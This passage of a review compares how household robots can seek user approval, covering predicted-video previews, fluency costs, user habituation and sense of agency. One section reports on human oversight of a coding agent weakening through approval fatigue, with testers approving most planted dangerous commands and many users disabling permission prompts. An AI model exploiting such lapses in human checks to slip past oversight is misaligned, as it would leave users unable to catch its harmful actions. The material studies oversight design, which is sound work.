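Participants judged significantly more accurately with the headset than with the monitor or by watching the real arm, but the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. Participants always watched the real arm first, so practice may account for some of the headset's advantage over it. Judging also took 38% less time with the headset than with the monitor. The paper reports a 62% reduction, which doesn't match its own figures.

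Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four. If they missed collisions as often as they rejected safe movements, they would catch 76% of errors with the headset and 66% with the monitor. In the earlier example of 1,000 instructions, previewing everything left more errors than the uncertainty gate if users caught fewer than 69%. The display could therefore determine which design is more reliable. That example also ignored the correct actions that users would refuse, which would be 24% of them with a headset. Movements might be easier to judge in a real kitchen, though, because Rosen and colleagues deliberately arranged the blocks so that it was hard to see them all from one place.

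Users can also respond to a preview by changing the scene, for example by moving the glass when they see the virtual arm pass through it. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people worked next to a robot with and without a display of its intentions. With the display, they bumped into the robot less often and were more likely to help by moving a badly placed tool before the robot tried to grasp it.

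The amount of detail in a preview affects how people respond. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, had 27 people steer a robot arm with a game controller while software helped them reach objects. One group saw no preview, another saw a sphere around the object the software had selected, and a third saw both the sphere and the intended path. The first group left 33% of the movement entirely to the software and the second left 39%, not a significant difference. The group that also saw the path left 58% to the software and found it more predictable. Showing the right target may therefore not be enough to make users comfortable with how the arm gets there. But users who are more willing to let the robot move are not necessarily better at noticing when it is wrong.

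Expert operators use these previews for checks that most home users couldn't make. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a transparent virtual robot that shows the upcoming movement, with markers for future footsteps and colours that show whether a movement is feasible. Operators inspect it for collisions and faulty solutions to the joint positions. In a robotics competition where a fall would have meant losing, a team used such previews before movements such as getting out of a car.

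### Legible motion

A robot can also reveal its intention through how it moves. *Legible motion* helps an observer work out the robot's goal, while *predictable motion* matches how the observer expects the robot to move. If two bowls stand side by side, a straight reach may look like a reach for either until the last moment. A reach that curves out to the plastic bowl's side reveals the choice earlier, but it may look odd to someone who already knows the goal.

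Legible motion needs no screen or headset, but the user has to be watching and must object before the movement ends. It therefore works more like a chance to veto than a request for confirmation. It also shows only the immediate target, so the user can tell which bowl the robot is reaching for but not that it plans to heat the bowl for ten minutes.

People can learn to predict a robot's movements, within limits. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed 25 people videos of a robot reaching for a bottle and asked which of three movements matched what they expected. They chose the robot's real movement 62% of the time before watching examples of how it moves, and 77% of the time afterward. When the robot moved in a less natural style, some motions never became highly predictable, even with more than twice as many examples. Practice also made people more comfortable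 beside the robot, but many then stood closer than was safe, where it might hit them if it did something unusual.

### Pictures of the goal

A robot can show the expected result of a movement instead of the movement itself. The system in *ImageWAM* (2026) uses an image-editing network to turn the current camera image into a picture of the scene after the next sequence of actions. Another network uses intermediate results from this process to choose the movements. If a designer displays the picture, the user can quickly check that the right bowl ends up in the right place, but can't see the route it takes.

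A preview may not show the whole result either. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing robots that tidy rooms, points out that a goal image doesn't specify where unseen objects should go and may be unable to show that one object belongs inside another. For example, a picture of a closed microwave looks the same whichever bowl is inside.

A generated picture can also contain things that won't happen. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) includes automated checks that compare the pictures before and after an action to find extra objects, spilled liquid or residue that the instruction doesn't call for. If a user has to approve a picture that shows a puddle beside the bowl, they can't tell whether the robot is about to spill the soup or the image model has made a mistake.

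### Predicted video

A video could in principle reveal the wrong bowl, the collision and the spill, but how much it reveals depends on what the model predicts. A world model predicts the result of movements the robot has already chosen, whereas a *world action model* produces both a video and the movements meant to achieve it. Some world action models generate the two together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes another design, in which the model generates the video first and a separate network works out the movements from it. The video then shows the intended result, which may differ from what the movements would cause.

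*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) measured this difference in one world action model at four points during training. The model generated videos, and a separate world model predicted what the accompanying movements would do from the same starting point. As training went on, the share of videos that showed the task succeeding rose from 18% to 50%, but the predicted results of the movements showed success in only 6% to 13% of cases throughout. A user who approved the successful-looking videos would have approved many movements that were likely to fail. Both figures come from predictions, so they don't show how often a real robot would have failed.

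*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tested model-generated videos by converting them into robot movements and running these in a physics simulator, with ten starting arrangements per task. Movements from the videos of Wan 2.6, the strongest general-purpose model, succeeded 20% of the time at putting an object on a plate and never at putting one in a drawer. After training on 50 demonstrations of each task, another model reached only 40% and 20%. The videos had scored almost perfectly on a standard test of visual plausibility. Movements converted from videos of real, successful robot runs worked about 96% of the time, so the conversion explains little of the failure.

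The errors can be hard to spot. In one video, fingers touch an object without gripping it, and the object rises anyway. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites similar findings from another test, in which plausible predictions left out disturbances that would make the robot fail or showed overly optimistic results. These errors matter most for a preview because they make a bad plan look good.

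Some newer results are better. *Cosmos 3* (2026) compared a model's predicted videos with simulator runs of the same short action sequences, in an environment that wasn't in the training data, and found a close match. *GreenWAM* (2026) compared predictions with what the camera saw after each sequence of actions. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the squared pixel error was typically about a ninth of what it would have been if the model had repeated the last real image. In one failure, the video correctly showed the robot leaving some blocks in the wrong order, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake. But in another failure, in a randomised scene, the video didn't match what happened. Previews may therefore be least reliable when users most need them, such as when the robot is working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

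Software can reject some misleading previews by checking whether the video and the planned movements agree. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) infers the robot's motion from the predicted video and compares it with the movements the model produced with that video. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the two predictions are consistent. Both can predict a successful grasp when the actual grasp would fail.

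### When there is no fixed plan to approve

A VLA doesn't have a complete plan to show, because it chooses only a short sequence of movements at a time. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as now the usual approach for robot policies. If the gripper pushes the bowl two centimetres to the side, its later movements change too. Asking the user to approve each sequence would be impractical, because a 30-second task would need 30 approvals if each sequence lasted a second.

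Previewing the whole task requires the images that the robot would see later. *EVO-WAM* (2026) notes that a conventional VLA needs either the real environment or a separate world model to provide them. With a world model, the two networks take turns, as in uncertainty-aware policy steering, with the VLA choosing movements and the world model predicting the resulting images. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that an error in one predicted image can then change both the outcome shown on the screen and the VLA's next movements.

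These errors add up, as they do over the steps of a plan. If each of 20 rounds of prediction had an independent 97% chance of being accurate enough, all 20 would be accurate enough only 54% of the time. Cosmos 3's close match over short sequences is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model could preview an entire task.

A designer can instead fix the plan in advance. In its real-world tests, *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026) converts a generated video of hand movements into a trajectory, which the robot replays without changes. A user who has seen that trajectory knows what the robot will try to do, but the robot can't adapt if someone moves an object. *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) gives the robot the predicted video as an example to follow only loosely. The robot also uses its real camera images, so it can correct spatial errors in the video.

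The second robot is more likely to pick up the bowl, but the user has approved only a rough guide. Their approval would mean more if it covered a few definite limits, such as which bowl to use and which area to avoid, and if separate software stopped the robot from violating them.

### Whether users can judge a predicted video

No published study appears to have tested whether users can catch a robot's mistakes in a predicted video before the robot moves. People have rated such videos for other purposes. In *MIND-V* (2025), 30 volunteers with technical backgrounds compared generated videos of robots doing long tasks. They chose the best video based on whether each one followed the instruction, looked physically plausible and was free of visual faults. They did not decide whether to let a robot act on it.

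The closest test of previews involved people's own actions rather than a robot's. In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people generated images and videos of what they could do next while painting digitally, playing a game or mixing a cocktail. The full system also showed the consequences of mistakes and compared alternative methods. In the painting task, more people completed the work correctly and without a recorded error with the full system than with ordinary augmented-reality guidance. Those using the full system also scored higher on a quiz afterwards than people who had augmented-reality guidance with generated video but without the extra explanations. Sun and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

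Interviews showed that users could match what they saw on the screen without understanding what it would allow later. A sun painted on the background of a picture looks the same as a sun on a separate layer, but only the second is easy to move afterwards. Robot videos would have this problem even if every frame were accurate. A plastic bowl of soup looks the same in the microwave whether or not the plastic can stand the heat.

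## What confirmation steps cost

Even a preview that revealed every error would slow the robot down, because the robot has to wait while the user checks the preview. Roboticists treat this as a loss of *fluency*, meaning how smoothly a person and a robot work together. Confirmation steps also take up the user's attention, which may matter more than the delay. A user who has already said yes fifty times may no longer be looking when the metal bowl appears.

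### Four measures of fluency

Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out four measures based on timing. Suppose a user and a robot spend 100 seconds preparing dinner together:

- *Human idle time* is the time the user spends doing nothing. If the user chops for 60 seconds and waits for 40, it is 40% of the task.
- *Robot idle time* is the same for the robot. If the arm moves for 70 seconds, it is 30%.
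- *Concurrent activity* is the time when both are working. If they overlap for 40 seconds, it is 40%.
- *Functional delay* is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next one. If the user puts down a bowl and the robot reaches for it three seconds later, the delay is three seconds.

In *MAD-TN*, Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel note that functional delay can be negative, for example when the robot starts reaching before the user has let go of the bowl. A robot that has to wait for confirmation can't anticipate the user in this way.

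Hoffman had viewers rate videos of simulated teams to test whether the measures match people's impressions. Their ratings correlated most strongly with functional delay and also with human idle time, but not with robot idle time or concurrent activity. Viewers found a team more fluent when the person was idle for longer, perhaps because they saw the chance to rest as a benefit. A confirmation step does badly on both functional delay and human idle time, since it adds a delay and gives the user something to do when they could have been resting.

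Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers for each measure. Timing made no difference to how viewers rated most of the eight statements. The clearest effect was that viewers thought the team more fluent when the person and robot were active together for 49% of the task instead of 28%. The evidence that longer functional delays made the robot seem less cooperative was weak. The four measures are therefore good for recording where the time goes, but they don't reliably predict how people will judge it. Viewers in both studies were also watching someone else wait, which is easier than waiting yourself.

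### Twelve steps, approved one by one or all at once

In this example of how much time waiting can add, a hypothetical robot clears a table in 12 steps of 8 seconds each, or 96 seconds in all. The user takes 4 seconds to confirm a step or answer a question, and 6 seconds to approve the whole plan.

| | Total time | Robot idle time | Times the robot needs the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 96 seconds | 0 | 0 |
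| Asks at 10% of steps | 101 seconds | 5% | 1.2 on average |
| Shows the whole plan once | 102 seconds | 6% | 1 |
| Asks at 58% of steps | 124 seconds | 22% | 7 on average |
| Shows every step | 144 seconds | 33% | 12 |

Uncertainty gates and plan previews can each take a little or a lot of the user's time. Showing the plan once takes about as long as a gate that seldom asks, and much less time than one that asks at 58% of steps, as KnowNo did when sorting food. Whether the user approves a whole plan or each step therefore matters as much as the choice between gate and preview. Six seconds may be too short for a long plan, particularly one the user can edit, since letting users edit plans raised workload in the SHRIMP study. But the user could study the plan for 48 seconds before the preview took as long as twelve separate confirmations.

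The robot could avoid most of the delay by previewing each step while it carries out the previous one. Only the first confirmation would then add to the task time, which would be 100 seconds. Task time would not capture the demands on the user, who would still spend 48 seconds on approvals, never have more than a few seconds free between them, and have to approve each step before seeing the result of the previous one.

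The timing of the robot's questions also matters. Someone who has just given an instruction is probably still nearby and can approve a plan at once, but a gate's questions come at unpredictable moments. If the user has gone to the next room and each answer takes a minute, a gate that asks at 10% of steps needs 168 seconds on average, longer than confirming every step with the user present. At that 10% rate, about 28% of tasks would finish without any questions if steps are independent, but the user can't tell in advance which ones.

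Real confirmations can take much longer than 4 seconds. Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues had a robot arm set a table with a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife for 14 people aged 62 to 82 (*Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots*, 2021). For half of them, the robot worked by itself once they had started it. For the others, it asked on a screen each time which item to bring and waited for an answer.

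| | Robot works by itself | Robot asks before each item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time | 159 seconds | 239 seconds |
| Robot idle time | 89 seconds | 156 seconds |
| Average delay | 5 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Time the user was active | 2 seconds | 31 seconds |

Asking added 80 seconds, or about 20 for each item. If every confirmation took that long, the twelve-step task would last more than five and a half minutes. These users had to choose an item, which takes more thought than saying yes. The exact figures are also uncertain because each group had seven people. Still, 4 seconds is probably too short for someone who is new to the robot.

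Olatunji and colleagues see some benefit in the extra time. They wanted to keep older people involved in the task, because people who stop using a skill can lose it. Most participants said they enjoyed the interaction, and those the robot asked also sat closer to it. The same 80 seconds would feel different to someone in a hurry, such as a person with guests at the door.

### Speed or control

Some people seem to mind the wait more than others. *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation* (title shortened) examined this with more than 100 people.

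In *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), participants watched videos of a proactive home assistant, a robot that offers help without waiting for an instruction. The robot used three styles of interaction. Communication and explanation raised trust, but in many cases the robot might also need to confirm an action before carrying it out. Some participants valued speed and efficiency, while others put control above everything else.

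An average rating would describe neither group well, so a single setting for everyone will annoy many users. However, the viewers did not have to wait through the confirmations in their own kitchens, and some who favoured control might change their minds after a week of doing so.

The same person can also want a robot to ask before some actions but not others. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, mainly to avoid surprises and injuries. They also wanted it to say where it would move and why. But they welcomed unrequested help in routines such as taking medication, or when their hands were full, which makes it hard to press a confirmation button.

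### How attention wears off

A confirmation step prevents an error only if the user is still paying attention. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call *habituation*. Most of the evidence on habituation to approval requests comes from computer security and software agents, so it should be applied to robots with some care.

*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain-imaging study, links habituation to neurons responding more weakly each time a stimulus is repeated. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a familiar text, but it becomes dangerous when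 an important message looks like all the others. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen if it resembles earlier ones. A robot that shows every preview in the same frame with the same green button risks habituating its users in this way.

Warnings can still affect behavior despite habituation. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, anti-fraud warnings slowed people down when they paid by phone, and the effect was larger at medium risk than at low or high risk.

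The closest parallel to a robot's confirmation steps is in coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this caused "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts.

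A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 instructions, a perfectly attentive user would approve 94% of the previews. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

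Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits habituation, although people who get through 50 prompts may click faster to begin with. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved more than four in five even near the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or cared less because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic published the results when it was replacing most of the prompts with its automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

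If a robot's users were as careless, previews would be nearly worthless. At a catch rate of 13.6%, previewing all 1,000 instructions would leave 50 errors, compared with 18 for the uncertainty gate. But a shell command takes some expertise to read, while a metal bowl outlined on a screen is easy to recognise. The 13.6% figure is therefore better evidence that users can miss most errors than of how many they would miss in a kitchen.

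Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. This suggests that people look harder at one plan than at dozens of small requests. But part of the difference must arise because plans leave more room for disagreement, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

People who tire of confirmation steps also turn them off. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point turned off the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A designer comparing preview-and-confirm with an uncertainty gate should therefore consider that users may eventually turn off the previews, leaving no other check in place.

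### Approval beforehand or correction afterwards

Management by exception, where the machine acts unless someone objects, removes most of the waiting, but experiments suggest that people then correct fewer mistakes.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers and labelled them as friendly, neutral or enemy. In the consent condition, the drone preselected a label and the person confirmed or changed it. In what the researchers call the veto condition, the drone filed the label itself and the person could review and change it later. This is looser than a veto window, because the person learns of the decision only after the drone has made it. Each five-minute mission included two wrong labels and two targets that the drones missed.

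| | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets correctly identified | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But participants left more wrong labels uncorrected under veto than in any other condition, and they found fewer of the missed targets than under consent. Each mission had only two wrong labels, so leaving them uncorrected could hardly change the overall accuracy. Removing the confirmation step saved almost no effort, probably because confirming a preselected label takes one click.

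Without confirmation, people also did worse on the targets the drones had missed, which no confirmation step covered because the drones had not reported them. People who had to confirm labels may have been more engaged with the whole mission. If that carries over to robots, a confirmation step could help a user notice errors that the preview doesn't show. Correcting an error late is also riskier in a kitchen, because a user can't undo spilled soup the way they can relabel a soldier on a map.

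Approving each action becomes harder as one person supervises more robots. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites earlier studies in which one operator could control four or five vehicles under management by consent, where the system acts only after the operator approves. That number increased greatly only under management by exception, where the system acts unless the operator objects. A warehouse supervisor with twenty robots is well beyond the limit for management by consent, though someone with a single robot at home is far from it.

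### When the robot rarely asks

When an uncertainty gate works well, the robot asks for help so rarely that the user may stop watching and then be slow to notice an error the robot makes confidently.

*Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers who work with automated signalling, found that those who understood the automation better and had more faith in it monitored it less and intervened less often. The study identifies complacency as a risk where safety depends on monitoring. But the signallers who understood the system best may have had good reason to leave it alone, so less monitoring isn't necessarily a mistake.

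Making the automation less reliable may not keep people alert either. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise reliable automation. Mind wandering did not depend on reliability, though it did affect how engaged people were with the task. If this holds for robots, a user's attention can drift even when the robot is unreliable enough to need watching.

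In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) had thirteen people operate a real robot arm remotely, by camera, to sort three objects into boxes of matching colours. Under manual control, they steered every movement. Under shared control, they brought the gripper near the object and the robot did the precise grasping and placing. Under supervisory control, the robot carried out the task while they confirmed its actions and corrected its mistakes.

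| With no robot errors | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to finish | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Estimated physical workload | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Time spent looking at the relevant areas | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Twelve of the 13 participants preferred supervisory control. Even with the confirmations, it took well under half as long as manual control, but participants looked away for more than half of the task.

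The researchers then made the robot pick the wrong object, use the wrong box or miss a grasp, with one to three errors in every six actions. Participants could correct an error only before they confirmed the action. They still succeeded in 71 of 78 trials under supervisory control and 73 of 78 under shared control, a difference too small to mean much, but some felt that shared control made them better at detecting errors.

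These people caught far more errors than the testers who approved dangerous commands, for fairly clear reasons: the errors were frequent and easy to see, the trials were short, and everyone knew the correct order of colours. The user of a household robot would get much less practice. In the example of 1,000 instructions, a user who previews everything sees an error about once in 17 previews. If a gate first picks out the uncertain instructions, only one in 50 of the remaining previews contains an error. A better gate therefore leaves fewer errors in the previews, which probably makes the user less attentive to them.

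Even when the robot made frequent errors, five of the 13 participants still preferred supervisory control, while five preferred manual control. One participant liked being able to "focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". The effort of correcting errors mattered more than how often they happened. Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use the robot's help when it missed grasps than when it chose the wrong object, which took longer to correct.

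Every trial in this part of the study contained at least one error, so Lin and colleagues can't show how quickly someone would react to the first mistake after weeks without any. An uncertainty gate leaves its user in that situation, where a confident error would do the most damage.

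## Whether users feel in control

Suppose an uncertainty gate worked perfectly, so the robot never made a confident error. A user asks it to take care of lunch. At one o'clock the robot is 99% sure the user would like the leftover soup, so it heats the soup and brings it to the table. The guess is right, but the user may still be annoyed because they wanted to choose the meal or decide when to stop working and eat.

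A gate based on confidence can't solve this problem, because the robot asks about the instructions it finds hardest to interpret, which may not involve the decisions the user cares about most. Preview-and-confirm gives the user a say in those decisions, but also in many others they would happily leave to the robot.

### Wanting control or fearing mistakes

People may want control over their home, meals and body for its own sake. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn of paternalism, where a robot acts for the user's benefit in ways the user doesn't know about or agree with. They also cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults, but this link doesn't show that having a robot ask more questions would make anyone healthier.

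People can also value taking part in an activity for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about handing everyday and work activities to AI agents, calls this the experiential value of human involvement. Someone who enjoys cooking may not want a robot to stir the sauce, even if it does it well. More capable agents therefore won't necessarily make people want more automation.

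But people may want control only because they expect mistakes, in which case they should want it less as the robot proves reliable. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation with AI help, people who preferred an AI adviser to one that acted for them mostly said they wanted to keep full control. However, the researchers hadn't told them how well the AI performed, so some may have doubted it. Participants in *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) imagined living with a robotic wall and wanted to start many of its actions themselves. One asked, "what if it predicts something wrong?" Cases where mistakes are rare or harmless would give better evidence that people value control for its own sake.

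### Judging and feeling that one is in control

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. Questionnaires ask people whether they felt in control or caused an outcome, which captures a considered judgement. To measure the more immediate feeling, psychologists use *intentional binding*, the tendency to underestimate the time between a deliberate action and its effect, such as pressing a key and hearing the tone it causes.

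In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both measures in an online game with 50 people. In some rounds, the participant pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a ghost on the screen moved that way, winning or losing points. In other rounds, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

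Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after adjustment for the length of the gap, but did not underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. This suggests that they felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates, but it greatly affected whether participants thought they had caused the movement. They mostly thought they had when they chose the direction, and mostly thought they hadn't when they pressed the space bar.

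A user who tells a robot which bowl to heat may therefore accept that they caused the result without feeling that they did it. Didion and colleagues suggest slowing people down so that they reflect on their responsibility. A confirmation step might do this, but the experiment didn't include one. Didion and colleagues also cite research in which voice commands weakened people's sense of agency, a possible drawback for robots that take spoken instructions.

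### Who programs the robot and who steers it

Yang and colleagues used a questionnaire. They showed 21 people a 90-second video of a mobile household robot, described four ways of running it, and asked how much agency each would give them. Participants rated six statements, about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model:

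| | User in charge | Third party in charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person steers the robot | 3.4 (the user steers) | 1.4 (a hired operator steers) |
| The robot acts by itself | 2.5 (the user has taught it) | 1.5 (the manufacturer has programmed it) |

Autonomous action lowered the rating by 0.87 points and third-party involvement lowered it by 2.00. The model also includes an interaction of +0.98, so when a third party was already in charge, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. Trust also affected the rating. For a participant who trusted the third party, the model predicts a rating of 2.6 for the hired operator, about the same as for the robot the user had taught.

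Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act autonomously and still preserve its user's sense of agency if the user programs it. The user-taught robot scored a full point higher than the manufacturer's, but its score of 2.5 was below the middle of the scale. In the descriptions, the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command, while the user-taught robot came with a controller for taking over. Participants may have disliked the unrequested chores or valued the controller, rather than caring who had written the program.

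Participants then ranked the four robots for different tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two that acted on their own. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often gave first place to the robot they would steer themselves. For fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly ranked the user-steered robot first, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot came last.

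This pattern fits a fear of mistakes at least as well as a wish for control for its own sake. One participant wrote about a high-risk task, "I only trust myself here." A gate that raises its threshold with the stakes would partly address that concern. But greater accuracy alone would not satisfy some participants. One called fetching the mail benign but still didn't want to give up all control over it, and another wanted the robot that played with their mother to be the one that "best represents me".

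The survey asked about hypothetical situations, and none of the participants had to steer the robot they ranked first. Steering it is much harder than it sounds. All 21 participants were between 18 and 34 and were recruited at one American university, and 18 were women.

### Choosing how much help to accept

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a real robot arm towards objects with a joystick. Software blended the user's direction with the direct route to the object:

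movement = α × robot's direction + (1 − α) × user's direction

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software chooses the direction. If the user pushes straight ahead while the object is directly to the right, the arm moves 45 degrees off the user's direction at α = 0.5 and about 72 degrees off at α = 0.75.

In the first part of the study, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. The more the software steered, the lower people rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Longer, less efficient paths correlated with a higher sense of agency (0.52). More help both shortens the path and takes control away from the user, so the correlation doesn't mean that inefficiency makes people feel in control. In some trials with a lot of help, the arm took a nearly direct path and participants still rated their agency above neutral.

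One explanation is the *comparator model*, which holds that people compare the result of an action with what they expected, and feel less agency when the two don't match. Consistent with this, ratings tended to be lower when the arm's movement deviated more from the direction the user had pushed. Help that fits what the user is already doing may therefore reduce the sense of agency very little.

In the second part, participants used a dial to set α, the level of help, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The dial started at 0.5. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position probably influenced these choices. Still, participants chose nearly full help about four times as often as none, although it had given them less sense of agency and the researchers had told them that speed didn't matter.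 People evidently want other things besides the feeling of control, such as an easier task. Even at full help, the arm moved only while participants worked the joystick, so they could stop it by letting go.

### Being fed by a robot

People who can't do a task themselves may think about control differently. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility limitations, most of them with spinal cord injuries. Complete control would make the arm almost useless to one participant, who had access to a similar arm without any automation and said it took about 45 minutes to steer one piece of fruit to his mouth. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half.

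In the least autonomous version, the user chose the fruit, the angle of the fork, when to bring the food over and the angle at which it reached the mouth. Three other versions each automated one of the last three choices. The researchers also deliberately introduced errors in the automated steps, such as a failed attempt to pick up the fruit.

The versions did not differ significantly in perceived control, effort or willingness to use the robot every day. Automating one choice didn't reduce the effort, probably because the robot still stopped to ask about the others. Eight more people with mobility impairments, who watched videos of the robot, showed no significant preference either. With ten people, a simple comparison of two versions can reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation, so the study could have missed a moderate preference. The study also favoured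 user control, because the researchers set up the robot so that the user's choices always worked.

In their comments, participants wanted control over some things and not others. One disliked the step-by-step version and wanted to give a single command, but added, "what I do want to control is the speed". Another thought autonomy was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure, which is close to an uncertainty gate. On average, participants would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Many were evidently willing to accept mistakes if they could eat without another person's help.

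The six participants with more severe limitations also gave the robot higher ratings than the other four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expect more of a robot. Being fed by a robot may give more control to someone who depends on a caregiver for every bite but reduce it for someone who can still eat alone.

### Control without commands

A user can also influence a robot without giving it instructions. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this *implicit control* in *Control Without Control*. The robot acts autonomously but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour, such as chewing, talking or turning away.

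*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) presents a feeding system of this kind. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up vibrations at the throat. Twice a second, the software predicts how long until the user wants the next bite. The arm moves closer if the predicted time is below a threshold, six seconds by default, and stops otherwise. A user who starts talking can therefore hold the arm back without thinking about it.

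Fifteen people without impairments compared the wearable sensors with two other methods. In one, they turned to a camera and opened their mouth to call for each bite. In the other, the robot fed them every 45 seconds. With the sensors, participants felt about as much in control as when they opened their mouth, and they reported less physical effort. Thirteen ranked the sensors first when eating alone, and ten did when eating in company. With so few people, the true share who would rank the sensors first could be from about 60% to 98% when eating alone, and from 38% to 88% in company.

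The predictions were poor, with an average error of 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for always guessing the average time. The method probably still worked because the arm kept adjusting. If it started moving too early, the user's next word or bite could stop it, so a wrong prediction did little harm.

Padmanabha and colleagues also tested the system at home with two people who had motor impairments. Both gave it the highest rating for control when eating alone. They could choose how readily the arm approached, and one picked the most cautious setting while the other picked the most assertive.

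Gupta and colleagues analysed comments from this study and from tests of CRAFTT, a feeding robot that changes its speed and distance in response to the user's face and head movements. Of the comments about the robot's responsiveness, 11 of 15 in this study and 13 of 15 in the CRAFTT tests described feeling in control because the robot responded to the user. These figures count comments, not participants. One researcher classified the comments for each system, and some of the team had helped to build the robots.

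A few people preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear signal. Some who tried CRAFTT preferred a version that always moved the same way. Mistakes also weakened people's feeling of control. One participant found that the wearable system sometimes missed their chewing, so they had to keep watching the arm. Others thought they had to sit unnaturally still to get food.

Implicit control can also make people feel more in control than they are. One person said of CRAFTT, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." But if the camera missed a grimace, the arm would keep coming. Gupta and colleagues mention that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override, and an arm that brings a fork to someone's face clearly needs one.

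### When people want the robot to ask

Differences between the tasks may explain why the feeding results seem to conflict with the robotic furniture study, in which older people often wanted the furniture to ask before closing a drawer. Chewing is a fairly clear sign that someone isn't ready for more food, but a person standing at an open drawer may have finished or may still be looking for something. The robot can also stop its arm partway if it misjudges when to offer a bite, whereas closing a drawer at the wrong time may pinch a finger.

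Their exceptions support this explanation. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, all four participants wanted the robotic cart to approach automatically when both their hands were full, which is a natural signal that someone needs help. But one participant wanted the cart to come over as a seat only on request, perhaps because people give no such obvious sign that they want to sit down.

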